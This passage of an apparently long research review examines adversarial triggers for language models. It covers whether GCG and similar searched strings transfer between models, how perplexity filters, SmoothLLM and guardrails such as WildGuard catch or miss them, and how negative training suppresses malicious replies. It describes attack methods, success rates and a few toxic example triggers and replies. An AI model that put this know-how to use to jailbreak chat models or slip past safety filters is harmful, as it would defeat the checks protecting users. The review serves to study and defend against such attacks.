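There is strong evidence that models have learned the abuse in toxic text itself. GPT-2 wrote racist texts that were not among the search's targets, and it also produces toxic text after ordinary sentences. Chat models were easier to steer to toxic sentences than to news headlines. Sheng and colleagues found that, with the same search, it was harder to make GPT-2 negative about white people than about Black people, and an accident of wording wouldn't consistently favor one group.

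The evidence about the wording of toxic triggers is much weaker. Much of the wording is probably accidental, since repeated searches on GPT-2 from different starting points ended at similar losses, and the triggers are mostly nonsense. But the studies that analyzed strings token by token used encyclopedia facts and neutral sentences, and the only comparable test on a toxic trigger is the one that changed the group name. A developer can therefore treat a toxic trigger as good evidence that the model has learned to write abuse, but can't reliably infer from the trigger's tokens which words will provoke it.

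Rakotonirina and colleagues' method could answer more of this question. Researchers could search for strings that make Pythia write abuse, delete and replace tokens to find which ones matter, and count how often those tokens occur near abuse in the public training data. Repeating the search on a copy trained on the same data from different random starting weights would then show which tokens depend on the data and which depend on the starting weights.

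## Whether a string found on one model works on another

Researchers can also test whether a trigger depends on an accident of one model's training by trying it on a different existing model, without training a second copy of the first. A trigger that works on several separately trained models must exploit something they share, such as similar training text or similar ways of processing language.

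### Two kinds of universality

Wallace and colleagues call a trigger universal if it works on any input to a given model, but other researchers also use the word for a string that works on many models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They call it intra-model transfer when a string found for one prompt works on other prompts to the same model, and inter-model transfer when it works on another model.

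A trigger is universal across inputs if it is likely to make a given model produce the unwanted output after almost any input. It is universal across models if it remains likely to work when the model changes. A trigger that succeeds after 90% of inputs on one model and 2% on another is universal only across inputs. Trigger search averages its loss over inputs but usually computes it on a single model, so the loss does not favor tokens that would also work on other models.

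When a string fails on a second model, this is weaker evidence that triggers are model-specific than it seems. The second model's tokenizer may split the string into different tokens, the model may have had better safety training, or the string may hardly have worked on the first model either. Successful transfer also needs careful interpretation, because many open chat models are fine-tuned from the same parent and inherit most of its weights, including any accidental weaknesses.

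### Early tests on related models

The racist trigger that Wallace and colleagues found on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 also worked on the 345-million-parameter version. Explicitly racist statements appeared in 63% of the smaller model's samples and 58% of the larger model's, and the larger model's text was more fluent. The models differ in size, so neither could have started from the other's weights, and the trigger's success is unlikely to be an accident of the smaller model. But both models were trained on the same 40 gigabytes of web text and use the same tokenizer. The trigger could therefore depend on something peculiar to that text, and Wallace and colleagues did not test it on a model trained on different text.

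Jones and colleagues tested a less closely related pair. They gave the much larger GPT-3 100 three-token prompts that ARCA had found for GPT-2, each of which had produced a two-token toxic comment. Half of the prompts produced the same first token as on GPT-2, 4% produced the identical comment, and 21% produced toxic text of some kind. Exact matches probably understate the similarity, since after one false statement about a politician, the two models made the same accusation in different words.

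Jones and colleagues conclude that a new training set and more parameters don't remove some kinds of bad behavior. That seems right, but the 21% has no baseline. Many of the prompts ARCA found for GPT-2 contain an insult, and GPT-3 might have continued any abusive prompt with more abuse. A fairer test would compare the searched prompts with equally rude prompts that weren't optimized.

### Shared and private parts of a trigger

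Wallace and colleagues' experiments on harmless tasks show more clearly what transfers. They searched for triggers using the averaged gradients of two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested the triggers on a third such model. Adding "nobody" cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first. This transfer would be expected of a trigger that exploits the training data, because all three models learned from the same examples.

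Triggers for question-answering models transferred less well. The one for "who" questions succeeded 48% of the time on the model used in the search, but only 4% to 22% of the time on three models with other designs. Wallace and colleagues then trained a second copy of the original model from a different random start and searched for triggers using both copies together. The new "who" trigger succeeded less often on the original model (34%), but its average success on the other three rose from 14% to 23%. For "where" questions, that average rose from 8% to 18%. Triggers for "when" and "why" questions showed no such gain. So for at least some triggers, part of the original success had come from the weights of one particular copy.

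Tokens that help a trigger on the original model can make it less effective on others. Removing any single token from a trigger reduced its success on the original model, but on one of the other models, the "why" trigger's success rate rose from 50% to 73% after the researchers removed "known" and some punctuation. They chose those tokens by testing removals on that same model, which inflates the gain, but 23 points is still large. The shortened trigger kept "because", which has a clear link to "why" questions in the training data.

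A larger study of AutoPrompt also found mixed results. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that elicit facts and tested them on 15 models. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model tested | Prompts found on the same model | Prompts found on BERT base | Prompts found on T5 large |
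|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 50.1% | 50.1% | 20.8% |
| BERT large | 49.5% | 47.0% | 26.4% |
| DistilBERT | 29.8% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| RoBERTa large | 44.1% | 37.8% | 26.1% |
| T5 large | 42.0% | 32.3% | 42.0% |

BERT base's prompts worked almost as well on BERT large as that model's own. T5's prompts scored below 26.9% on both BERT models, which is the score from always giving the most common answer for each type of fact. Training on the same text does not guarantee that prompts transfer well. On DistilBERT, a smaller model trained on the same text as BERT base, BERT base's prompts got only about half as many answers as DistilBERT's own. BERT base's prompts transferred much better to RoBERTa large, which was trained on ten times as much text, only some of it the same.

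The researchers also changed AutoPrompt so that one model proposed replacement tokens and another chose among them. With BERT base proposing and T5 large choosing, the prompts averaged 29.5% across all the models, compared with 26.9% for prompts found on BERT base alone and 18.9% for T5 large alone. They also contained more real English words (86%, against 82% and 72%), which fits the idea that the transferable part of a string is closer to ordinary language. But pairing BERT base with a GPT-2 model barely helped, and pairing T5 large with the same GPT-2 model did worse than T5 large alone, so searching with two models doesn't reliably remove the parts of a string that don't transfer.

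### Strings that fail on other chat models

In 2023, the researchers who introduced GCG reported that its strings worked on many chat models, including ones whose weights they did not have. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this claim on 13 open models. They measured compliance with harmful requests rather than toxic text.

The researchers ran GCG three times on each source, either one model or a group of models, and each run produced a 20-token trigger. Each search used 25 harmful requests and could take up to 24 hours. A second model labeled the replies as harmful or harmless. The researchers then reported the attack success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it, counting negative values as zero. This avoids crediting a trigger with harmful replies that the model would have given anyway. If a model complies with 8% of plain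 requests and 28% of requests with the trigger, the change is 20 points.

They first used three sources that the earlier work had found to transfer well, all based on Vicuna alone or on Vicuna and Guanaco. The mean change was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. All three had been trained with preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons which replies people prefer. Some triggers did work on Guanaco 7B and MPT 7B. Guanaco and Vicuna are both fine-tuned from LLaMA, so they may share incidental quirks as well as similar learned behavior. MPT is the more interesting case because it was developed separately from LLaMA.

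Models whose safety training consisted only of fine-tuning on example replies were much less resistant to triggers. Meade and colleagues made one by fine-tuning the base Llama 2 7B on replies from its chat version. On five sets of harmful requests without triggers, it gave harmful replies only 0.2% of the time, almost as rarely as the chat model. Yet GCG found working triggers for it within a few steps. Triggers found on other models also tended to work better on models of this kind, although OpenChat 3.5, which had no preference training, resisted them.

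Triggers reportedly failed to transfer even between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, in either direction. If shared training text were enough for transfer, triggers found on one should have worked on the other, as they did with the two GPT-2 models. But the triggers found on Llama 2 13B raised the success rate on that model itself by only 4 points on average, and two of the three elicited no harmful replies, so their failure on the 7B model mainly shows that the search failed. The comparison with GPT-2 is also uneven, because GPT-2 had no trained refusals for a trigger to overcome.

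In the same study, triggers that worked on a broad range of requests didn't work consistently across models. On several fine-tuned models, triggers optimized on 25 requests worked about as well on 25 new ones and often worked on requests from other collections, including one about hate speech.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that GCG doesn't reliably find widely transferable triggers, not that no such triggers exist. They have since renamed the paper *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, which suits this narrower conclusion better.

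### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Ball and colleagues studied transfer on a larger scale, using 100 GCG strings for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four chat models. They found that strings from Llama 3.2 1B worked much better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's strings did on Llama. Llama was the harder model to attack, so transfer can fail because the target is more resistant as well as because of peculiarities of the string.

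The researchers measured how strings affected each model's "refusal direction", which is its average internal activation for harmful requests minus its average for harmless ones. The further a string moved the model's state away from refusal along this direction, the more likely it was to work on requests it had not been optimized for. This held for all four models, and also for Llama's strings on Qwen. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a string that worked on one also worked on the other. Successful strings therefore share an effect on refusal more than a connection with any subject. A string could weaken refusal without revealing anything about the model's associations with a group of people.

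Shared habits may matter more than shared text. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model they recorded which 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts had the internal representations closest to that of a given prompt. If G and G′ are the sets of neighboring pairs in two models, the models' similarity is

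|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

If two models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbors, they share 50 out of 150 distinct pairs, and their similarity is one third. The researchers then gave every model 10,329 adversarial prompts. An attack's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on another when the two were highly similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar.

That is only a correlation, but Angell and colleagues also made models more similar directly, by training them to imitate how a model from another family answered harmless requests. Attacks on the trained models then worked better on the model they imitated, although the training had included none of its replies to harmful requests. Accidental features of each model's weights can't easily explain this. The attack prompts used 33 strategies, including role-play and translation into rarer languages, so the result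 applies to attacks on chat models in general and only indirectly to gibberish strings.

Other results concern models and their fine-tuned versions. In *One Leak Away* (2025), a classifier used the internal representations of Llama 2 7B to predict, with about 75% accuracy, which attacks would work on a fine-tuned version the classifier had not seen. But fine-tuning can also make a model much harder to attack. In *TrapSuffix* (2026), Du, Fang and colleagues adjusted a small part of several models' weights to mislead searches for adversarial strings, and the average success rate of such attacks fell below 0.01%.

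### Consequences for the three views

Researchers can use transfer to decide which found strings are worth interpreting. "Nobody" works across models, and its link to the training data was already clear. GPT-2's racist trigger passes a weaker test, because the second model it works on was trained on the same text. A string that works on only one model may still elicit abuse that the model has learned, but its wording is poor evidence of what people wrote in the training data.

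Inconsistent transfer fits the skeptics' view that much of a string is accidental, and it makes a published string less dangerous than Wallace and colleagues feared. But it doesn't show that the strings reveal only brittleness. If they revealed only brittleness, they should fail on all but closely related models, yet some strings found on Vicuna worked on MPT, and many found on Llama worked on Qwen.

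Developers who want training negatives can't rely on strings found on other models, either for training or for testing, and need to run a new search on each model. The triggers that Meade and colleagues transferred to Llama 2 7B had almost no effect on it, but when Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG directly on that model, it complied with 34.5% of their harmful requests. The two studies used different requests, but the gap is wide enough to show that a model can resist nearly all strings found on other models and still be vulnerable to strings found on it directly.

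## Whether unnatural wording makes the strings irrelevant

Skeptics can argue that strings found by search matter little in practice, even if they show that a model has learned to write abuse, because users never type them and developers can filter out the ones attackers send. Researchers have tested both claims by measuring how unusual the strings are, looking for fluent inputs with the same effect, and running filters on real attacks.

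### The odds of typing a trigger by accident

Mehrabi and colleagues had the small version of DialoGPT play both sides of 100 conversations. Half began with a neutral topic from a Wikipedia-based collection and half with a more sensitive one from Reddit. In the third turn, one side sent an attack, and the researchers counted how often the other side gave a toxic reply.

One attack used plain six-token triggers found with Wallace and colleagues' method. They had an average perplexity of about 10⁷ under GPT-2, compared with 39 for DialoGPT's usual conversation. A model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,000 on any text, so GPT-2 gives the triggers a lower probability than that model would.

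A six-token string with a perplexity of 10⁷ has a probability of 10⁻⁴², so no user will type it by accident. An ordinary six-token sentence with a perplexity of 39 is also rare, with a probability of about one in 3.5 billion. But it is a better test input because it resembles many sentences that users do send, and a model will probably respond to those in similar ways. The fact that nobody types the strings therefore matters most if the model produces abuse only in response to gibberish.

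### Triggers that fit into a conversation

Mehrabi and colleagues tried two ways of making the triggers more natural. The first added the log-probability of the trigger's own tokens to the search's score, much as ARCA later did for prompts. This lowered the average perplexity to about 10⁴, still far above that of normal text. Even a readable trigger could be unrelated to the conversation around it.

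Their other method searches for a single word and has the chatbot expand it into ten possible messages, using the conversation so far as context. Three toxicity classifiers score the messages, and the attacker sends the most toxic one. These messages had an average perplexity of about 160, because the chatbot had written nearly all of the text.

Three people rated each of 100 conversations per attack. They gave the expanded one-word triggers the best scores for fluency, relevance and coherence, and the plain triggers poor scores on all three. They judged about 20% of the replies toxic, with little difference between the attacks. When the attacker chose messages for the fluent attack using only one of the classifiers, the other two still classified the replies as toxic about as often, so the attack was not just exploiting one classifier's mistakes.

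These results suggest that gibberish isn't necessary, but the attacks being compared differ in more than wording. The fluent attack sends the most toxic of ten messages, and a rude message tends to get a rude reply. When the researchers sent the least toxic of the ten instead, the average Perspective API score of the attacking messages fell from 0.61 to 0.10, and that of the replies fell from 0.21 to 0.11. Much of the fluent attack's success therefore comes from provocation. Text that is both fluent and harmless is harder to search for, and the version that required both was the least successful on DialoGPT.

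### Natural triggers for text classifiers

Classifiers allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can ban opinion words from the triggers, as Wallace and colleagues did for film reviews. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, kept the ban but used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Their search uses the gradient of the classifier's loss to adjust these numbers instead of swapping words. It keeps the numbers close to their starting values because the generator writes worse text when they move too far.

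One of the resulting triggers, "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", lowered the classifier's accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 8.6%. An eight-word trigger from Wallace and colleagues' search lowered it to 2.9%. On positive reviews, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 27.0% with a natural trigger and to 15.5% with one from Wallace and colleagues' search. Natural wording made the attack weaker, but most of the effect remained.

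The phrases are only partly natural. When people compared a new trigger with an old one, 78% of their judgments favored the new one as more natural and 11% favored the old one. When they judged texts separately, they called 44% of the new attack texts natural, compared with 23% of the old ones and 83% of real text. But in attacks on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the new triggers had a lower average loss under GPT-2 than the ordinary sentences did, so a perplexity filter strict enough to block them would also block much ordinary text.

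Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. They kept the original token search but allowed only common part-of-speech sequences, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalized high perplexity. One of their triggers, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", is readable, and their best triggers lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to about 4%.

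This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Arockiaraj and colleagues didn't ban opinion words. A person who read that phrase before a positive review might also hesitate over the label. Writing "bad bad bad" before the reviews was enough to lower accuracy to 38%. Their defense is more informative. After 100 rounds of searching for triggers and retraining the classifier on them, accuracy on negative reviews under attack rose from 3% to 49%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews did not fall.

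Neither experiment involves text generation. A trigger for a film-review classifier only has to change its choice between two labels, whereas a trigger for a chatbot has to make abuse more likely than all the harmless replies the chatbot could give.

### Half a million ordinary questions

Perez and colleagues provide the best evidence that a chatbot can produce offensive text after fluent, harmless input. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and used Gopher to write the test questions. They gave Gopher the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and sampled 500,000 different continuations. A classifier trained on conversations between people and chatbots labeled 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) offensive.

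Offensive questions can't explain all of these failures. Only about 2.3% of the generated questions were offensive, so even if every one had received an offensive reply, they would account for 2.3 of the 3.7 percentage points. At least a third of the failures must therefore have followed inoffensive questions, though this bound is rough because the classifier makes mistakes on both questions and replies. The 3.7% is also not the rate that users would encounter, because they don't choose their questions from Gopher's list, but somebody might ask any of these questions.

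The researchers then trained the question writer to elicit offensive replies more often, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. This is the same formula as the unlikelihood loss, but here training increases it. A penalty for moving too far from the original question writer kept the questions varied.

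With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Training had converged on rewordings of one successful question. A search for fluent questions can therefore settle on a narrow pattern, just as a token search can. A developer who fixed only the chatbot's answer to that question would have fixed one problem, however many rewordings had exposed it. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and provocative as those written by paid human testers.

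Human testers and models also asked different kinds of questions. Of the human testers' questions, 36% were offensive, compared with at most 19% of those written by models trained with reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues conclude that human and model testing complement each other.

### How a perplexity filter works

The skeptics' other claim concerns attackers, who can send gibberish deliberately. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that computes the logarithm of a prompt's perplexity, which equals its average loss per token, and blocks the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest value in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. All of those requests pass because the filter is meant to detect strange wording, not harmful intent.

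A filter that averages over the whole prompt can miss a short string in a long request. Suppose 60 ordinary tokens have an average loss of 3 and a 20-token string after them has an average loss of 9. The overall average is 4.5, a perplexity of about 90, although the string alone has a perplexity of about 8,100. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a windowed filter, which divides the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and blocks the prompt if any chunk's perplexity exceeds a threshold.

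On five chat models, at most 1% of requests with a GCG string passed the plain filter, and none passed the windowed one. The filters also blocked some ordinary prompts. On average, the plain filter blocked 6.3% of them and the windowed filter blocked 8.9%, though on one model the windowed filter blocked 16%.

False alarms can outnumber attacks when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a string found by token search, a filter that blocks 6.3% of ordinary prompts produces about 630 false alarms for every attack it catches. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting so many users unacceptable. They suggest sending flagged prompts to other checks instead, where a false alarm uses some computation but doesn't deny anyone an answer.

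A search can also be set to favor fluent text, but in the 2023 tests this soon made the attack no more successful than the plain requests.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Later tests were less favorable to perplexity filters. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 guardrails, which are systems that check a chat model's prompts or replies. The perplexity filter had the fewest false alarms, but it let through 62% of the GCG strings made for Llama 3 8B and reduced the attack's success rate only from 13% to 10%. The test used 100 requests, so the filter blocked 38 strings, but only about three of those had worked without it.

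Wang and colleagues set the threshold in nearly the same way as Jain and colleagues, but they used a different model to measure perplexity, and their strings targeted a different chat model. A filter's catch rate therefore depends on which model measures the perplexity, which prompts set the threshold and which strings the attacker sends.

The same filter blocked none of the other attacks Wang and colleagues tried, including requests that people had disguised by hand. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated most of this comparison with their own guardrail, also called SelfGrader. It has a language model grade a prompt from 0 to 100, once for how malicious it is and once for how harmless. It reads the grades from the probabilities of the number tokens, without generating any text. WildGuard, another guardrail in the comparison, is a language model trained to recognize harmful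 prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that passed each guardrail.

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Perplexity filter | WildGuard | SelfGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG strings | 62% | 2% | 2% |
| Handwritten disguises | 100% | 3% | 1% |
| Readable text from an automatic search | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Requests broken into pieces | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Translated requests | 100% | 81% | 12% |
| Conversations over several turns | 100% | 96% | 0% |

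SelfGrader blocked about 2% of ordinary prompts. Both newer guardrails stop GCG strings without needing to detect the gibberish, probably because a GCG string comes with a harmful request that a language model can still read. A trigger like GPT-2's contains no request, so a guardrail that checks for harmful intent has much less to detect. Perplexity is more useful against such triggers. Rando and Vaiter found that their strings, which also contain no request, differ from natural text in perplexity even more than attacks that add a string to a request. They expect that a perplexity test could detect them.

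Searched text is harder to detect when it is fluent. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 attacks from GCG and four other methods, three of them designed to keep the text fluent. They chose 1,012 ordinary prompts with about the same perplexities as the fluent attacks. On Llama 2 7B, whole-prompt perplexity distinguished attacks from ordinary prompts no better than chance. This shows that a perplexity filter can't tell attacks from ordinary prompts when both are equally unusual, as questions in many languages can be. It doesn't show how well a filter would work on real traffic, because the ordinary prompts were chosen to produce this result.

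Windowed filters did somewhat better, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.74. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect score is 1. But half of the prompts in this collection were attacks, so flagging every prompt would score 0.67.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues' own detector reached 0.82. It measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, rather than how unlikely each token was. It compares this uncertainty with the typical level in the developer's fixed instructions and adds the differences to a running total that never falls below zero. Starting from zero, a difference of 2 followed by one of -2.5 returns the total to zero, while four differences of 1 in a row raise it to 4. The detector therefore responds to long stretches of uncertainty rather than brief spikes. Searched text often causes such stretches even when it reads well.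 Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used the detector to decide which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier, which cut the classifier's runs by 17% to 22% with little change in what it caught.

Perplexity filters fail on fluent attacks written by people. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 disguised harmful requests, mostly from public forums and collections, on six open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The perplexity filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. Its inventors had built it for statistically unusual strings and had said that it fails on handwritten prompts, so Pratap and colleagues don't blame its design. Four of the six models refused all 100 requests without any filter, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense.

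They also tested SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote on the replies. In earlier tests it had reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%, because a few changed characters usually break a searched string. The fluent requests had an average success rate of 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.3% without it. This supports part of the skeptics' case, because it shows that searched strings depend on their exact tokens in a way that fluent attacks don't, and that a defense that exploits this can leave the model just as vulnerable to ordinary language.

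### Checking the reply instead of the prompt

Mehrabi and colleagues designed their defense to look for abuse in the chatbot's replies, because a filter on prompts would have to anticipate every kind of attack. A toxicity classifier checks each draft reply. If it classifies the draft as toxic, the defense finds the word that contributed most to that classification, and then the word in the user's message that contributed most to the chatbot generating that word. It masks the user's word and has the chatbot write a new reply. If necessary, it repeats the process and masks more words.

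The final replies to all the automatic attacks passed the classifier, usually after the defense had masked a single word. This result is partly guaranteed, because the defense repeats until the classifier accepts the reply. Other classifiers give a more independent measure. When the researchers applied one round of the defense to GPT-2 on the 100,000 prompts of *RealToxicityPrompts*, toxic continuations fell by 81% according to the classifier that guided the defense, but by only 31% and 23% according to two others.

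The researchers also attacked DialoGPT by hand and got a toxic reply in 10% of cases. One round of masking reduced those toxic replies by 70%. They had developed the defense with searched attacks, so the result shows that a developer can use such attacks to build a defense that also works against handwritten ones. It doesn't prove that searched and handwritten messages cause toxic replies in the same way, since masking an influential word would change almost any reply.

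An easier solution is to change the subject whenever a draft reply is toxic. This removes the abuse as reliably as masking does, but human raters found the resulting replies much less relevant to the conversation.

### The part of the objection that survives

The skeptics are right that gibberish strings can't show how often users will encounter abuse. A perplexity filter also makes a published gibberish string less useful to an attacker, especially if the string contains no readable request. But the 62% pass rate on Llama 3 shows that filters don't reliably stop even GCG.

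The objection is wrong if it means that models produce abuse only because of the gibberish. Gopher's chatbot gave offensive replies to questions that anyone might ask, and DialoGPT replied with abuse to fluent provocation about as often as to nonsense. A filter blocks some of the prompts that elicit such replies but doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still produce them in response to prompts that pass.

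The unnatural wording matters for training only if learning to avoid an insult after gibberish leaves a model just as likely to write it after ordinary language.

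## Training small dialogue models on found inputs

Two papers on small dialogue models test most directly whether found inputs work as negative training examples. In 2018, He and Glass wrote a list of malicious replies and searched for inputs that made the models likely to give them. In 2019, they used such inputs to train models against these replies, then searched again to see how many of the replies they could still elicit.

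### Searching for one reply at a time

The models are recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind GPT-2 and later chatbots. Each model reads one message of up to 15 words and writes a reply. He and Glass trained separate models on Ubuntu support chats, recorded telephone conversations (Switchboard) and film subtitles (OpenSubtitles). The chats and phone calls are mostly friendly, but the subtitles contain many insults and threats.

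For their 2018 paper, He and Glass wrote 200 short malicious replies, such as "shut up", and expanded the list to 1,000 by adding openings such as "oh" and "well". They first tried to elicit these replies by adjusting the input embeddings freely, as in a soft prompt. With greedy decoding, the Ubuntu model gave 7.2% of the malicious replies. A version that pushed the input toward real words elicited 1.7% of them, and none once they rounded the result to actual words. Rounding also reduced the success rate on ordinary replies from 63.4% to zero.

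He and Glass therefore designed gibbs-enum, a search that uses only real words at every step. Like trigger search, published a year later, it tests a gradient-based shortlist of 100 words at each position and repeatedly sweeps over the input until nothing improves. They ran it from ten random starts. Gibbs-enum looks for a complete input that elicits one particular reply, so each reply needs its own search, whereas trigger search looks for one string that elicits many possible texts.

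To check the search, they also ran it on 500 ordinary replies that the Ubuntu model was known to produce. It found inputs that produced 65% or 83% of them, depending on the model's design, so this search can also miss inputs that exist.

### What counts as a hit

With greedy decoding, the search elicited no malicious replies from the Ubuntu and Switchboard models and at most 6.6% of the list from the OpenSubtitles models. He and Glass therefore turned to sampling, and asked whether an input could make a malicious reply about as likely, word for word, as a real one. Let T be the model's average log-probability for the words of real replies in the test data. If pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of m words in the malicious reply, including a marker for its end, a strict hit requires

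log pᵢ > T for every i

and an average hit requires only

(1/m) Σ log pᵢ > T

For the Ubuntu model in the 2019 paper, T is −4.08, or a probability of 1.7%. Suppose the three words of a reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.001 and 0.5. Their average log-probability is −2.8, which is above T, so the reply is an average hit even though the model almost never writes the middle word, which may be the insult. The reply isn't a strict hit, because the middle word's log-probability is −6.9, which is below T.

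Even a strict hit doesn't mean a user would often see the reply. "I will kill you" has four words and an end marker. If each has a probability of 1.7%, the model writes the whole sentence about once in 700 million samples. Any specific real reply of that length is typically just as rare, because there are so many things a person could say. A hit therefore shows that the model assigns a threat about as much probability as a real answer, which is alarming, but the hit rate doesn't measure how often the model produces abuse.

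He and Glass also ran searches that required the input to resemble something a user would write. Each search starts from a sentence generated by a separate language model and adds the input's average loss under that model to the search's score. The final input must be at least as likely as an average sentence from the test conversations. On the Ubuntu model, the input "ok give me a minute to see what you have in the first place" met this requirement and made "no one will help you" a hit.

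In the 2018 paper, ruling out gibberish inputs lowered strict hits from 16.7% to 10.2% of the list on one Ubuntu model, and from 29.4% to 9.8% on one OpenSubtitles model. Gibberish made the replies easier to elicit, but many could be elicited without it.

### Training against the replies

For the 2019 paper, He and Glass wrote one list of 500 malicious replies for training and another of 500 for testing. Their method, negative training, takes a reply b from the training list and uses gibbs-enum to find an input x* that makes it likely. If b is a hit, the method changes the model's weights θ to lower the reply's log-probability:

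θ ← θ − α ∇ log P(b | x*)

Here α is the step size. The method then takes an ordinary message u and its real reply r from the original training data and raises the log-probability of r:

θ ← θ + α λ ∇ log P(r | u)

The weight λ was 0.1 for Ubuntu and 1 for the other two datasets. The method alternates these steps until b is no longer a hit after x*, then moves on to another reply. It goes through the whole list 20 times, running a new search for each reply on each pass. Eventually, the search failed for many replies that had been hits at the start.

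The two lists share no sentences, but the test replies closely resemble the training ones. For example, "you are stupid" is on the training list and "you are so stupid" is on the test list. In further runs, He and Glass added 500 or 2,000 automatic paraphrases of the training replies, such as "shut your mouth" for "you shut up".

The table shows the share of the 500 test replies that the search could still turn into hits, with and without requiring natural input. It also gives each model's perplexity on ordinary conversations, where an increase means training made the model worse at predicting normal replies.

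| Dataset | Training replies | Hits, any input | Perplexity | Hits, natural input | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | None | 12.6% | 59.49 | 5.2% | 59.49 |
| Ubuntu | 500 | 2.0% | 60.42 | 1.4% | 59.97 |
| Ubuntu | 1,000 | 1.4% | 60.72 | 1.0% | 60.21 |
| Ubuntu | 2,500 | 0.0% | 62.11 | 0.0% | 63.37 |
| Switchboard | None | 27.6% | 42.81 | 21.0% | 42.81 |
| Switchboard | 500 | 13.4% | 42.91 | 9.4% | 42.70 |
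| Switchboard | 1,000 | 5.0% | 42.96 | 4.0% | 42.76 |
| Switchboard | 2,500 | 2.6% | 43.51 | 1.6% | 43.24 |
| OpenSubtitles | None | 36.6% | 70.81 | 13.6% | 70.81 |
| OpenSubtitles | 500 | 12.2% | 77.90 | 6.6% | 73.48 |
| OpenSubtitles | 1,000 | 7.0% | 68.77 | 4.6% | 68.92 |
| OpenSubtitles | 2,500 | 6.0% | 74.07 | 3.6% | 75.90 |

The Switchboard figures count average hits, because strict hits were very rare there, so they aren't comparable with the others. The paper's text gives 12.6% as Ubuntu's rate after negative training, but its results table lists it as the rate before.

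Training on 500 replies reduced the number of test hits on Ubuntu from 63 to 10. The models had never trained on the test replies, so they had learned to avoid more than the specific sentences in the training set. The effect on unseen replies varied between datasets. On Switchboard, the hit rate fell from 27.8% to 3.8% for the training replies but was still 13.4% for the test replies. With 2,000 paraphrases, the rates were 1.3% for the training replies and 2.6% for the test replies, so rewording the same insults helped the training generalize to new ones.

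Searches for natural inputs found fewer hits from the start, and training on 500 replies reduced them by about as much: 73% on Ubuntu, 55% on Switchboard and 51% on OpenSubtitles, compared with 84%, 51% and 67% for unrestricted inputs. This doesn't show that training on gibberish protects a model against ordinary language. The perplexities differ between the two halves of the table, which means that He and Glass trained separate models for each kind of input, and they tested each model only with the kind it was trained on. Searching for natural inputs on the models trained on unrestricted ones would have tested the skeptics' objection directly.

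The training did little harm to ordinary conversation on Ubuntu and Switchboard. Perplexity on Ubuntu rose by 1.6% with 500 training replies and by 4.4% with 2,500 when the search was unrestricted. On OpenSubtitles it rose by 10% with 500 replies but fell below its original value with 1,000, so chance probably affected the exact figures. More than 90% of the models' ten most likely replies to ordinary messages stayed the same. People rated the quality of replies only in a separate experiment that used negative training against dull replies such as "I don't know".

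### Damage to common words

As a harmful side effect, negative training sometimes made words that were common in the malicious replies, such as "you", unlikely even in normal text, especially when λ was small. The way the two kinds of loss act on a single word may explain this.

A model turns the logit a of each word into a probability p by taking eᵃ and dividing it by the sum of the same quantity over all words. If a word's logit rises slightly while the others stay fixed, its probability changes at the rate

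dp/da = p(1 − p)

Negative training lowers log p. By the chain rule,

d(log p)/da = (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p

so each step pushes the logit down in proportion to 1 − p. Unlikelihood training instead lowers −log(1 − p), for which

d(−log(1 − p))/da = (1/(1 − p)) × p(1 − p) = p

This agrees with the gradient that Welleck and colleagues give for their loss. For a word with a probability of 0.5, their loss and lowering log p directly both push the word down with a strength of 0.5. For a rare word with a probability of 0.01, lowering log p directly gives a push of 0.99, almost the largest possible, while their loss gives 0.01.

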